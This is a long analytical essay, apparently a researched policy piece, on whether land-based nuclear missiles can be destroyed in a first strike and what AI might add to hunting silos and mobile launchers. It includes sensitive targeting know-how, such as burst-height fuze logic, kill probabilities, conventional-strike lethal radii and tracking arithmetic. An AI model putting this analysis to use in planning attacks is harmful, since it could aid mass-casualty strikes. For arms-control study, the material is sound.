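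Part of the American improvement came from a better fuze, the device that decides when a warhead explodes. An older submarine-launched warhead exploded at a fixed height. If it was flying slightly too far, it passed over the silo and went off beyond it, although it had just crossed a dome-shaped space above the silo in which an explosion would have destroyed the missile. The burst-height fuze described by Kristensen and colleagues makes use of that space:

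1. At 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed the warhead much, the fuze measures its altitude.
2. If the warhead is higher than planned, it is on course to overshoot, and the fuze works out by roughly how much.
3. The fuze then sets off the explosion while the warhead is still inside the dome.

Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo, by about one CEP, so that more errors are overshoots that the fuze can correct. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of a 100-kiloton warhead exploding close enough to destroy a 10,000 psi silo from about 50 to 86 percent, with no change in the missile's accuracy. Against a 2,000 psi target, the chance rises from 83 to 99 percent. They estimated in 2017 that the United States could aim two such warheads at each of Russia's 136 silo-based missiles and use only 272 of the 506 it had deployed. These percentages exclude missiles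 that fail in flight, and the fuze can't correct for a warhead that drifts too far to the left or right.

Accuracy has also weakened the argument from fratricide. According to Ludvik's *Article Review 88* (2017), Lieber and Press reason that a modern warhead may fail to arrive but will not miss. If the first warhead works, it destroys the silo, so the second matters only when the first breaks down, and then there is no explosion to get in its way. The attacker can therefore send a spare to make up for breakdowns.

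This reasoning depends on how hard the silos are. By Kristensen and colleagues' figures, about one explosion in seven would leave a 10,000 psi silo intact and still throw up dust over it. Dust can also come from explosions at neighbouring silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculate that the cloud from a half-megaton explosion is five kilometres across after a minute. China's desert silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to time hundreds of arrivals closely to keep late warheads out of debris from nearby explosions.

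Better accuracy has weakened some of the other objections from 1983, most of all those about the CEP, the yield and the hardness of the silo. A warhead that normally lands well inside the lethal radius can be somewhat less accurate or powerful than expected and still destroy its target, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Bias matters less for the same reason, unless the attacker gives up the extra margin by using a smaller warhead. Unreliability is still a problem, because better guidance doesn't help a missile that fails to launch. Nobody has rehearsed an attack with hundreds of missiles at once, and a calculation that treats failures as independent would miss a fault shared by all of them.

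Greater accuracy may also make an attack more tempting because fewer people would die. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that a Soviet strike on American silos would cause 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, which made it hard to believe that the United States would not retaliate. According to Ludvik, Lieber and Press argue that accurate low-yield warheads can explode high enough to avoid most radioactive fallout and still destroy hardened targets. Bunn and Tsipis had foreseen a strike with fewer casualties and thought it would make nuclear war more likely.

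### Could conventional missiles do the job?

A leader unwilling to use nuclear weapons first might be more willing to use conventional ones. Ludvik notes that governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly tended to prefer conventional weapons. Snyder calculates that two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the smaller air-launched JASSM, could destroy missiles in silos about as reliably as nuclear warheads can.

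The formula for blast pressure doesn't work for a conventional bomb, whose pulse is much shorter, and no one outside the relevant governments knows how much shock a missile in its silo can withstand. Snyder therefore estimated how a nuclear explosion just strong enough to wreck the missile would shake the silo, then calculated how close a buried conventional explosion would have to be to compress the shock absorbers equally. He estimated that a Tomahawk that burrows about seven metres into the soil would have to explode within nine metres of the centre of a 1,500 psi silo. For JASSM, the distance was just under six metres.

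These distances are tiny, but the American government says its precision weapons have a CEP of less than three metres. Snyder estimates that with a CEP of exactly three metres, a Tomahawk would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying a Russian or Chinese silo, and a JASSM a 92 percent chance. The table compares weapons against a harder, 2,000 psi silo and assumes that every missile arrives. The first row comes from Bunn and Tsipis and the others from Snyder, whose figure for the W76-1 leaves out the benefit of the new fuze.

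| Weapon | Yield | CEP | Kill probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-19 (1983 estimate) | 550 kilotons | 250 m | 63% |
| American submarine warhead W76-1 | 90 kilotons | 90 m | 84% |
| American Minuteman III warhead | 300 kilotons | 120 m | 92% |
| American submarine warhead W88 | 455 kilotons | 90 m | 99% |
| Russian SS-18 | 800 kilotons | 120 m | 99% |
| Tomahawk, conventional | under 1 ton | 3 m | 98% |
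| JASSM, conventional | under 1 ton | 3 m | 74% |

These figures come from the corrected version of Snyder's article. They depend on a simple model of the shock absorbers as a spring and on ground measurements from a 1957 nuclear test in Nevada, which Snyder extends to higher pressures. He says the result should be checked with a more detailed simulation. Where he was unsure, he mostly chose values that made the conventional missile less likely to succeed. When he made every assumption unfavourable to the missile at once, including a CEP of four metres, the Tomahawk's chance of success fell to 80 percent against a 1,500 psi silo and 59 percent against a 2,000 psi one.

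Snyder also assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the silo is and that the aim is unbiased. A ten-metre mapping error would make no difference to a half-megaton warhead, but it would leave the silo outside a Tomahawk's lethal radius. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) argued that conventional weapons need a direct hit on a hardened target, and that jamming, bad weather or air defences can spoil their accuracy. Snyder's work suggests that a very near miss would be enough.

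The larger problem is that Tomahawks are slow and some silos may be out of their range. A ballistic missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, but a Tomahawk would need nearly two hours to cover its 1,600-kilometre range. A defender that noticed several hundred of them coming would have time to fire its own missiles. Snyder thinks Tomahawks could reach Russian and Chinese silos from plausible launch points, but according to Kristensen and Korda's work on China, the new desert silo fields are out of range.

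Snyder replies that defenders may not see the missiles. Long-range radar struggles to detect a small missile flying close to the ground, especially at night, and he expects an enemy to destroy such radars before attacking the silos. He puts the effective range of Russia's S-400 air defence system at only about 40 kilometres. The strikes might also be spread over several days during a conventional war, and a government might hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons if the strikes had killed nobody. This is plausible for a few silos but harder to believe for an entire force, and Snyder accepts that a large attack is more likely to be noticed. If defences stopped a fifth of the missiles, a 99.8 percent chance of destroying a silo would fall to about 80 percent, so the outcome would depend much more on air defence than on the physics of the explosion.

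### What AI could add

AI can do little to help an attacker find silos, but it might help work out which ones are loaded. An attacker who couldn't tell which of China's 320 desert silos hold missiles would need 640 warheads to aim two at each. If software could identify 100 loaded silos from traffic and maintenance work, 200 warheads would be enough. Chinese crews could defeat this method by servicing empty silos as though they were loaded.

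*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI-assisted research could make missile guidance more precise, allowing a strike that kills few enough people to be politically feasible. The best American nuclear warheads have little left to gain from this. The W88 already has a 99 percent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo, and the remaining risk of failure comes mostly from unreliability. Better guidance could do more for states with less accurate missiles and for conventional weapons. The Tomahawk can already steer by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Better image recognition might keep it accurate when an enemy jams satellite navigation or when smoke or snow has changed the view.

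A narrow improvement in the right component can matter more than a general lead in AI. The current fuze is based on one from the 1980s that was described, in a passage quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". The 1980s fuze did a calculation from one altitude reading, which is modest by present standards, yet its successor roughly tripled the killing power of the warheads that carry it.

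AI could also help plan an attack by timing hundreds of warhead arrivals to avoid fratricide and quickly assigning a spare warhead when a missile fails. It could get more out of limited test data, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made, such as how a modern silo behaves under a real nuclear explosion. A detailed simulation built on guesses about hardness might make an attack more likely by making leaders too confident that it would succeed.

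If AI lowers the cost of designing and building accurate cruise missiles and drones, that may be its most important contribution to an attack on silos. Suppose defences stop half of these weapons and each one that gets through has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance of destroying a silo is then 45 percent with one weapon, 91 percent with four and 99 percent with eight. An attacker with enough cheap weapons could make up for poor odds on each, though a larger salvo would be easier to detect.

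Defenders can also use AI. Snyder considers detection the first difficulty in protecting a silo against cruise missiles, and AI that picked out low-flying missiles from radar clutter would give guns and interceptors more time to shoot them down. He also suggests placing strong wires or cages above the silo, which could slow a missile before it burrowed into the ground, although some of these might obstruct the defender's own launch.

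## Do vulnerable land-based missiles make war more likely?

A government that expects an attack to destroy its silo missiles can save them only by firing them before the enemy's warheads arrive. Strategists call this the "use them or lose them" problem. The government can instead ride out the attack, waiting until the warheads have landed and then retaliating with whatever survives. A government that rides out attacks can't start a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor, but it will lose most of its silo missiles if the attack is real.

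Launch on warning avoids that loss but risks firing on a false alarm. Planners also speak of launch under attack, which Snyder (2018) defines in *The Future of the ICBM Force* as waiting for high confidence that a massive attack is under way. Reaching that confidence takes time, which leaves a leader fewer minutes to decide.

### How many minutes does a leader have?

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach another continent, while a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Part of that time passes before any leader hears of the attack. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) relays a Pentagon statement that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes. After a leader orders a launch, crews still have to receive and check the order,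 and their missiles have to clear the silos.

The table assumes four minutes for the alert, five minutes to carry out a launch order and a 12-minute flight for the submarine's missile.

| | ICBM | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches commanders | minute 4 | minute 4 |
| Last moment to order a launch | minute 25 | minute 7 |
| Warheads land | minute 30 | minute 12 |
| Time to assess and decide | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |

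Even the 21 minutes are optimistic, because a careful government would want a second kind of sensor to confirm the first one's warning. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars detect the warheads later. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) puts the range of China's large warning radars at about 4,000 kilometres. A warhead travels about seven kilometres a second, so the radar would detect it about ten minutes before impact. Under the table's assumptions, a leader who waited for the radar would have five minutes left.

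Schelling's odds, described earlier, can be used to estimate how sure a leader should be before firing. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would start a war with a loss of 100, and that waiting out a real attack would add a loss of only 5, because submarines would still retaliate. The odds are 100 to 5, so the leader should fire only if at least 95 percent sure. The numbers are invented, but the extra loss from waiting should be small for any country with submarines that its enemy can't find.

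### The window of vulnerability

In January 1976 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who had helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, warned in *Foreign Affairs* that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, at least in theory. The scenario that worried him and his allies ran roughly like this:

1. Soviet ICBMs destroy most American silo missiles, using only part of the Soviet force.
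2. The president still has submarines, but their missiles are too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and are useful mainly against cities.
3. If the president attacks Soviet cities, the Soviet Union destroys American ones with the missiles it held back.
4. The president therefore gives in. Soviet leaders who foresee this can press harder in a crisis without firing at all.

On this view, the United States could still retaliate but would have no good reason to. The period of danger became known as the "window of vulnerability", and Ronald Reagan promised in his 1980 campaign to close it. Historians later judged the Soviet capability theoretical, but the arithmetic behind the worry about silos was sound.

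Both superpowers had begun putting several warheads on each missile. If two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy the same 500 silos with 100 missiles, using 1,000 warheads to eliminate 5,000 and keeping 900 missiles in reserve. The silos are as hard to destroy as before, but both governments now know that striking first would give them an advantage.

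The United States responded with a new missile, the MX, which carried ten warheads and would therefore be an attractive target unless the Air Force could hide it. In 1979 Jimmy Carter approved a plan to shuttle 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, so that an attacker would have to hit all 23 shelters assigned to a missile to be sure of destroying it. Ranchers, environmentalists and the Mormon church objected, and Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. His administration then proposed "Dense Pack", 100 silos so close together that the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them, but Congress refused to fund it.

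In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It argued that critics had looked at the silos in isolation. If the Soviet Union fired its ICBMs and submarine missiles together, the submarine missiles would hit American bomber bases well before the ICBMs reached the silos. The president could then launch the silo missiles knowing that nuclear weapons had already exploded on American soil. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed at once, the bombers would have time to take off.

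The Air Force put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos in Wyoming from 1986, although the vulnerability of those silos had started a decade of argument over where to base MX. It was the most valuable American missile, and two Soviet warheads might destroy the ten it carried. Plans to put MX on trains and to build a small mobile missile ended with the Cold War. The United States retired MX in 2005 and by 2014 had cut each Minuteman III to a single warhead, which did more to make the silos unattractive targets than any of the basing schemes. Dodge (2025) observes in *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value* that Minuteman is still in service 40 years later, despite the doubts that it could survive an attack.

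### Are silo missiles worth keeping?

William Perry, the American defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, wants to scrap the land-based missiles. He fears that a president who received a false warning would feel pressure to fire them before they were destroyed, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. Dodge replies that an accidental launch is very unlikely because crews need an authenticated order from the president, and that in peacetime the missiles are aimed at open ocean. These safeguards protect against a technical fault or a rogue crew, but they don't address Perry's concern that a president might give a valid order because of a mistaken warning.

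People who favour keeping the silos rely more on the number of warheads needed to attack them. Aiming two warheads at each of the 400 loaded silos would take 800. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so it would have about 1,000 left after such an attack, but China's entire stockpile of about 620 would not be enough. James Mattis, who later became defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that an attacker would need two, three or four warheads for each missile. At four per missile, the attack would take 1,600. The United States also keeps about 50 empty silos, which an attacker would have to target as well unless it knew which ones were empty.

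Dodge adds that such a large attack would be an unmistakable declaration of war. She argues that without the silos, an enemy could destroy the nuclear targets on American soil with a few warheads and concentrate its research on finding submarines. She also thinks that only nuclear weapons can destroy silos, whereas an enemy could attack bombers and submarines with conventional weapons and leave its intentions unclear. Snyder's later work on cruise missiles casts doubt on the claim that silos can withstand conventional weapons, although getting hundreds of these missiles to Montana unnoticed would be hard.

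Snyder agrees that only 13 targets would remain without the ICBMs: three bomber bases, two submarine bases and eight submarines at sea. But no known technology can reliably find those submarines, and he estimated that each carries roughly 100 warheads. He concludes that the silos add little while the submarines are safe, and would be a poor backup if the submarines became vulnerable, because the silo missiles would have to be fired within minutes.

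The two also disagree about casualties. Dodge cites a calculation that a war with Russia might cause 75 million casualties with the silos and 125 million without them, reasoning that silos draw warheads away from the rest of the country. Snyder answers that even under the New START limit of 1,550 warheads, Russia would have had 750 left after attacking the silos, more than enough to destroy American society. He also cites a 1986 study which estimated that an attack on the 1,000 silos of the time and their control centres would kill between 2.4 and 15 million people. The disagreement depends on what Russia would do with warheads that had no silos to hit. A leader bent on destroying the United States might aim them at cities, but one trying only to reduce the damage to Russia would have little reason to fire them.

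Snyder worries about that second kind of leader. He doubts that vulnerable silos would invite an attack in peacetime, since the submarines would survive to retaliate. But in a conventional war that seemed certain to turn nuclear, a government might strike the silos to reduce the number of warheads that would hit it. Schelling made a similar argument in 1987. Removing America's land-based missiles would leave many Soviet ones without a purpose, he wrote, and "we may gain a lot by dismantling their targets instead."

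Much of this dispute concerns launch on warning more than the silos. A silo absorbs enemy warheads whether or not its missile is ever launched, so the United States could keep the silos, plan to ride out an attack and still impose most of the burden that Mattis described. An attacker could never be sure that a president would wait. Dodge opposes taking the missiles off alert because they would lose their speed, which she counts among their most important attributes, and because putting them back on alert in a crisis could look threatening. But a president can keep the missiles on alert and still decide not to fire on warning. Their speed may also be worth less than it seems. Snyder cites a 1993 congressional audit that found no operationally meaningful difference in time to target between ICBMs and submarine missiles.

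### Sentinel

The United States is keeping its silo missiles and replacing Minuteman III with a new one, Sentinel. Rising costs triggered a mandatory review of the programme in 2024, after which the Pentagon put the total at about $141 billion, 81 percent above its 2020 estimate. That figure is now out of date, and Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that updated figures are not ready. As a result of the review, Sentinel also lost its approval to proceed with full development. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the Pentagon was close to restoring that approval.

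Sentinel's first test flight, once due in 2023, should now take place in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The Air Force expects to field the missile in the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). Until then, it has to keep Minuteman III working, a missile designed to last ten years that has been in service since 1970.

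Most of the trouble comes from construction. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the program must replace more than 600 facilities across five states. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos but found many too worn or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to build 450 new ones, and Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that up to 120 may be on land the Air Force has not yet bought.

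Replacing the missiles one for one doesn't change how many warheads an attacker would need or how many it could destroy. The new silos will be as easy to locate as the old ones, partly because the Air Force has to publish an environmental review of where it wants to build. The number of warheads on each missile could matter more. Dodge welcomes the ability to put up to three on an American ICBM as Russia and China expand their arsenals. But if all 400 missiles carried three, 800 attacking warheads could destroy 1,200 warheads instead of 400, which would again make the silos tempting targets.

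### China's silos and launch on warning

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has more than doubled that number since. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate. Some American officials think China wants parity or the power to coerce its neighbours. The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list reported that Beijing publicly showed part of the programme in September 2026, after five years of silence about the desert silo fields (*FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima*, 2026).

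Attacking the desert silos with two warheads each would take more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed, but few of the missiles would survive. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes a model in which no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs survive an American first strike, even if every silo holds a missile. The kill-probability formula gives a similar result, with about three of 320 silos surviving if each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. The estimate assumes that China doesn't fire first. CSIS concludes that the silos force an attacker to use more warheads but do little for China's ability to retaliate unless China can launch while under attack.

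China has been building the means to launch on warning, which is to fire its missiles before incoming warheads land. Gorgoń counts three to five warning satellites and at least seven large radars, and describes a reported case in which a missile brigade fired and dispersed a minute before enemy warheads were due. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon thinks the loaded silos are "very likely intended to support" a Chinese version of launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls early warning counterstrike. In its own arms control paper, Beijing says only that it is improving early warning and rapid response.

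Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, alert forces and command arrangements for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) likewise cautions that the worst-case predictions of some American officials are possible but not the most likely.

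Launch on warning would also be hard to reconcile with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A 2013 Chinese military text quoted by Gorgoń allows a counterstrike once it is certain that enemy missiles are on the way. In 2019, however, a senior Chinese arms control official urged every nuclear power to give up launch on warning, saying that it violates the no-first-use principle.

A half-built warning system may be worse than none. Gorgoń notes that with only three satellites, losing one could blind the whole network, so a technical failure during a crisis might look like the start of an attack. An enemy planning a real attack would have good reason to disable the satellites first. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns of a related danger in a conventional war, where Chinese leaders might use nuclear weapons early if they feared losing them to continuing American strikes.

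### Russia's stronger reasons to hurry

Russia's ICBMs carry an average of almost three warheads each, and an attacker would need about 250 warheads to aim two at every Russian silo. By the arithmetic of the 1970s, which compared the warheads an attacker destroyed with the warheads it used, Russian silos are much better targets than American ones.

Russia has long planned for launch on warning. In 2018 Putin said Russia's policy was to fire once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for Russian territory. The 2024 deterrence policy lists reliable information about a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. It also lists a massed attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones once they cross the border, so Russia might now launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack by weapons that often carry no nuclear warhead.

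Russia could also mistake an American launch at another country for an attack on itself. Snyder points out that American ICBMs would have to fly over Russia to reach plausible targets in China, North Korea or Iran. Russian commanders would have only minutes to determine that the missiles were not aimed at them.

### What fear of AI would add

AI can do little to help an attacker find silos, but it could make the missiles in them more dangerous by undermining confidence in the weapons meant to survive an attack that destroys the silos.

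For the United States, those weapons are the submarines. In the earlier example, the leader needed to be 95 percent sure of an attack before launching because losing the silo missiles would add a loss of only 5. If the leader came to believe that AI had exposed the submarines too, riding out an attack might add a loss of 50. The odds would fall to 100 to 50, and the leader would need to be only 67 percent sure. A warning that the leader would once have waited out could then lead to a launch, even though the warning system would be no more reliable.

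Chinese researchers worry that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

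Even if that estimate is right, an American ICBM would still take half an hour to arrive, so China would have as much time to react after a launch as it does now. But China could lose the time before a launch in which it expects to join its stored warheads to its missiles. A government that could no longer count on having that time would want to keep warheads on its missiles every day and have authority in place to fire them quickly. These changes would make China harder to disarm, but they would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

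If Russian commanders believed that AI could track their mobile launchers, they would have to treat the launchers like silos and fire their missiles just as quickly. Russia could instead send more submarines to sea or use more decoys, but those options take money and preparation, while launch on warning is already its policy.

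## Can AI find missiles that move on land?

Mobile launchers survive by moving and hiding, but according to Lieber and Press (2017), most countries keep them in hardened shelters in peacetime and plan to send some out during a conflict. An attacker who struck before the launchers left would mostly be aiming at fixed targets, as with silos, while one who struck later would have to find any launchers already on the road.

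### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a launcher on the move, an attacker has to do five things in order:

1. detect something that might be a launcher, such as a large vehicle on a road near a missile base;
2. identify it as a launcher and not a lorry or a decoy;
3. track it, or find it again after every gap in coverage;
4. pass its position to whoever controls the weapon;
5. hit it before it has moved out of range of the explosion.

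AI can help most by speeding up identification. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to sort drone video with machine learning. AI can also combine weak clues, such as a blurred radar image, a burst of radio traffic and a warm engine, which might mean little alone but together could point to a launcher. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), an FPRI report by the strategist Paul Bracken, argues that AI, drones and data analysis are making these missiles easier to find. But software can't shorten the wait for a satellite's next pass or the flight time of an attacking missile.

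These delays matter because the launcher keeps moving. At 50 km/h it covers about 17 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if a satellite saw it 20 minutes ago, it could now be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square kilometres. If the satellite saw it five minutes ago, the circle is only about 55 square kilometres, one-sixteenth of the area.

A 100-kiloton warhead exploding in the air produces a blast pressure of at least 5 psi, enough to knock down most houses, out to about three kilometres. In the table, that pressure is assumed to wreck a launcher too. The warhead numbers for open country are minimums, because the circles of damage must overlap to leave no gaps.

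| Time since last sighting | Area, if the launcher can go anywhere | Warheads needed | Length of road, if it must stay on one road | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55 sq km | 2 | 8 km | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 314 sq km | 12 | 20 km | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 870 sq km | 31 | 33 km | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 sq km | 70 | 50 km | 9 |

Most real cases fall between the two extremes. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that a Russian mobile ICBM is about 22 metres long and weighs 47 tonnes, and that launchers for such missiles must stay mostly on roads. A launcher in a dense road network has many more places to go than one in a mountain valley.

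Suppose analysts need 15 minutes to find a launcher in a batch of images, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes 12 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 1,590 square kilometres. Software that found it in one minute would cut the area to about 370 square kilometres. Even instant analysis would leave 314, because the launcher moves while the missile is in the air. For an ICBM with a 30-minute flight, the area can't fall below about 1,960 square kilometres. The time a leader takes to decide and crews take to carry out the order would make all these areas larger.

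An attacker could avoid this limit with a weapon that changes course as new sightings come in. An armed drone already circling nearby might hit a launcher within a minute or two. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, argues that AI makes this kind of search more practical because one operator can manage many drones that coordinate among themselves. Coordinating drones may be AI's most important contribution to the hunt. But the drones would still have to survive over enemy territory until the order to attack came, so their usefulness depends as much on air defences as on software.

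An attacker with enough warheads can also make up for poor tracking by bombarding every place a launcher might be. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied how China's DF-31 missiles would fare against a radar satellite system the United States was then proposing. He doubted the satellites could follow the launchers continuously if China took countermeasures, but concluded that the missiles' survival was still not guaranteed because of the size of the American arsenal.

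### The failed hunt in Iraq

The best-known attempt to destroy mobile missiles from the air went badly. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. An official postwar survey, quoted by Loss, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar sensors. Iraqi crews also hid their launchers well and drove off soon after firing.

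Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 15 American intelligence agencies and military commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Iraqi forces might use for Scud missiles. No Scuds appeared, so nobody learned whether the preparation would have worked.

The 1991 hunt is weak evidence about what an attacker could do now. The coalition had few drones, and its radar satellites could not pick out moving vehicles. A Scud launcher is also smaller than an ICBM launcher and needs less support. Loss himself cites scholars who consider it a poor comparison for these and other reasons. But the coalition controlled the sky, an advantage that anyone hunting Russian or Chinese launchers would lack.

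### How much could modern sensors see?

Lieber and Press tested the newer technology on a hypothetical American operation against North Korea's mobile missiles. They made a digital map of the country's roads and calculated which stretches a sensor could see past the mountains.

The analysis starts with satellites that carry synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a sharp image, and newer processing can also detect moving vehicles. In the model, a satellite covers 90 percent of North Korea's roads on an average usable pass and makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

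With drones added to the model, four large ones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could watch 54 percent of the roads continuously. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each allowed five minutes to fly towards a suspicious vehicle, could inspect targets on 84 percent of them. Together, the two groups could cover 97 percent.

These percentages measure how much road the sensors could see, and seeing the road is easier than destroying the launchers on it. As Loss notes, the model assumes that every launcher a sensor sees is correctly identified. It also assumes that the stealthy drones get through and that another sensor directs their search.

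Satellite coverage alone would leave large gaps. In 24 minutes a launcher could drive 20 kilometres, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Lieber and Press reply that crews racing between shelters would need precise knowledge of satellite orbits and would have little room for error. The orbits may be easier to learn than this suggests, since amateur astronomers publish those of many spy satellites. A sample research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) argues that earlier work had played down such gaps, which would let launchers repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen.

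Small chances of losing a launcher also add up. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding the same launcher again after each 24-minute gap has only a 46 percent chance of still knowing where it is after six hours. A launcher that parks among other vehicles, or enters a tunnel with several lookalikes, may force the attacker to start its search again.

*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, models tracking itself. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how well they would detect launchers. He then calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the area where each launcher might be, much as in the table above but with real nuclear forces. He found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites, that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures,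 some of which countries already had, could defeat it.

In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars implicitly assume that crews operate their launchers badly. By his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate could easily keep the missiles safe now, and technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future.

Much of the disagreement depends on which country is hiding the missiles. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia more than 140 times. Drones flying along the coast could see little of the interior of either, and both have much better air defences than North Korea. Lieber and Press themselves say that rich countries can keep their forces safe at considerable cost, while poorer ones will struggle. Their model is therefore good evidence that North Korea would struggle to protect its missiles, but it provides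 little evidence about whether the United States could track Russia's 198 mobile ICBM launchers.

### Radar satellites and image recognition since then

MacDonald's figure of 50 satellites no longer seems unrealistic. By mid-2025 the Finnish company ICEYE alone had launched more than 50 small radar satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, launched more than 200 satellites between 2023 and 2025, though it has not said how many carry radar. The United States is also developing satellites to track moving vehicles on the ground, which it used to do with aircraft.

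Tracking launchers depends on what each satellite can do as well as how many there are. A small radar satellite has limited power and can usually scan for only a short part of each orbit. The modes that produce its sharpest images cover the smallest areas, and those that detect moving vehicles lose a launcher when it stops. MacDonald's 50 satellites were meant to track launchers continuously, which 50 commercial ones would not necessarily be able to do.

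A radar satellite in a much higher orbit could stay over one region and avoid gaps in coverage. China launched the first such satellite in 2023. Its images reportedly show details down to about 20 metres, so a mobile ICBM launcher would fill roughly one pixel. An analyst might notice that something had moved, but would need another sensor to identify it.

By 2025, Project Maven had grown from an experiment with drone video into a military system with more than 20,000 users. Its growth shows that armed forces find AI useful for sorting intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that AI can find nuclear launchers, since most of the targets Maven has helped find belonged to enemies with far fewer means of hiding them. Governments keep their results against nuclear launchers secret.

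### Would the software recognise a launcher?

Loss and Johnson (2019) argue in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that AI will not become reliable enough for a disarming strike. Their first concern is training data. An image-recognition program learns from labelled examples, and there are many pictures of lorries but few of missile launchers. If only one picture in 1,000 shows a launcher, a program can be 99.9 percent accurate by labelling every picture a lorry. Adding artificial pictures of launchers makes the program less likely to miss a real launcher but more likely to mistake a lorry for one.

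Even a good program would produce many false alarms, because launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 large lorries. The program recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. It reports 199 launchers, but 100 of them are lorries, and it misses one real launcher.

Kallenborn replies that analysts could check the AI's reports against other images and send a drone to take a closer look. In the example, a second sensor with the same error rates would rule out nearly all the lorries, though it would probably also rule out one real launcher. But the check takes time, and a launcher can move another four kilometres in five minutes. The second sensor also helps this much only if the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a good decoy is designed to fool both.

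Parts of Loss and Johnson's case are outdated. They wrote that AI couldn't learn rich concepts from a few examples or infer a vehicle's purpose from its appearance. Newer models first train on enormous general collections of images, so they need fewer examples to recognize a launcher. They can also use context, such as escort vehicles or a route that began at a missile base. Kallenborn points out that intelligence agencies may have far better images than the public.

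Their point about testing has held up better. An attacker can rehearse against its own vehicles or simulated ones, but it can't test a disarming strike on a real enemy and correct the mistakes. The enemy may have changed its launchers' appearance or saved its best decoys for a war. A program that had found 99 percent of launchers in exercises might do much worse in a real strike, and no one would know until the surviving missiles were launched. Better AI doesn't remove this uncertainty, although it might make leaders forget about it.

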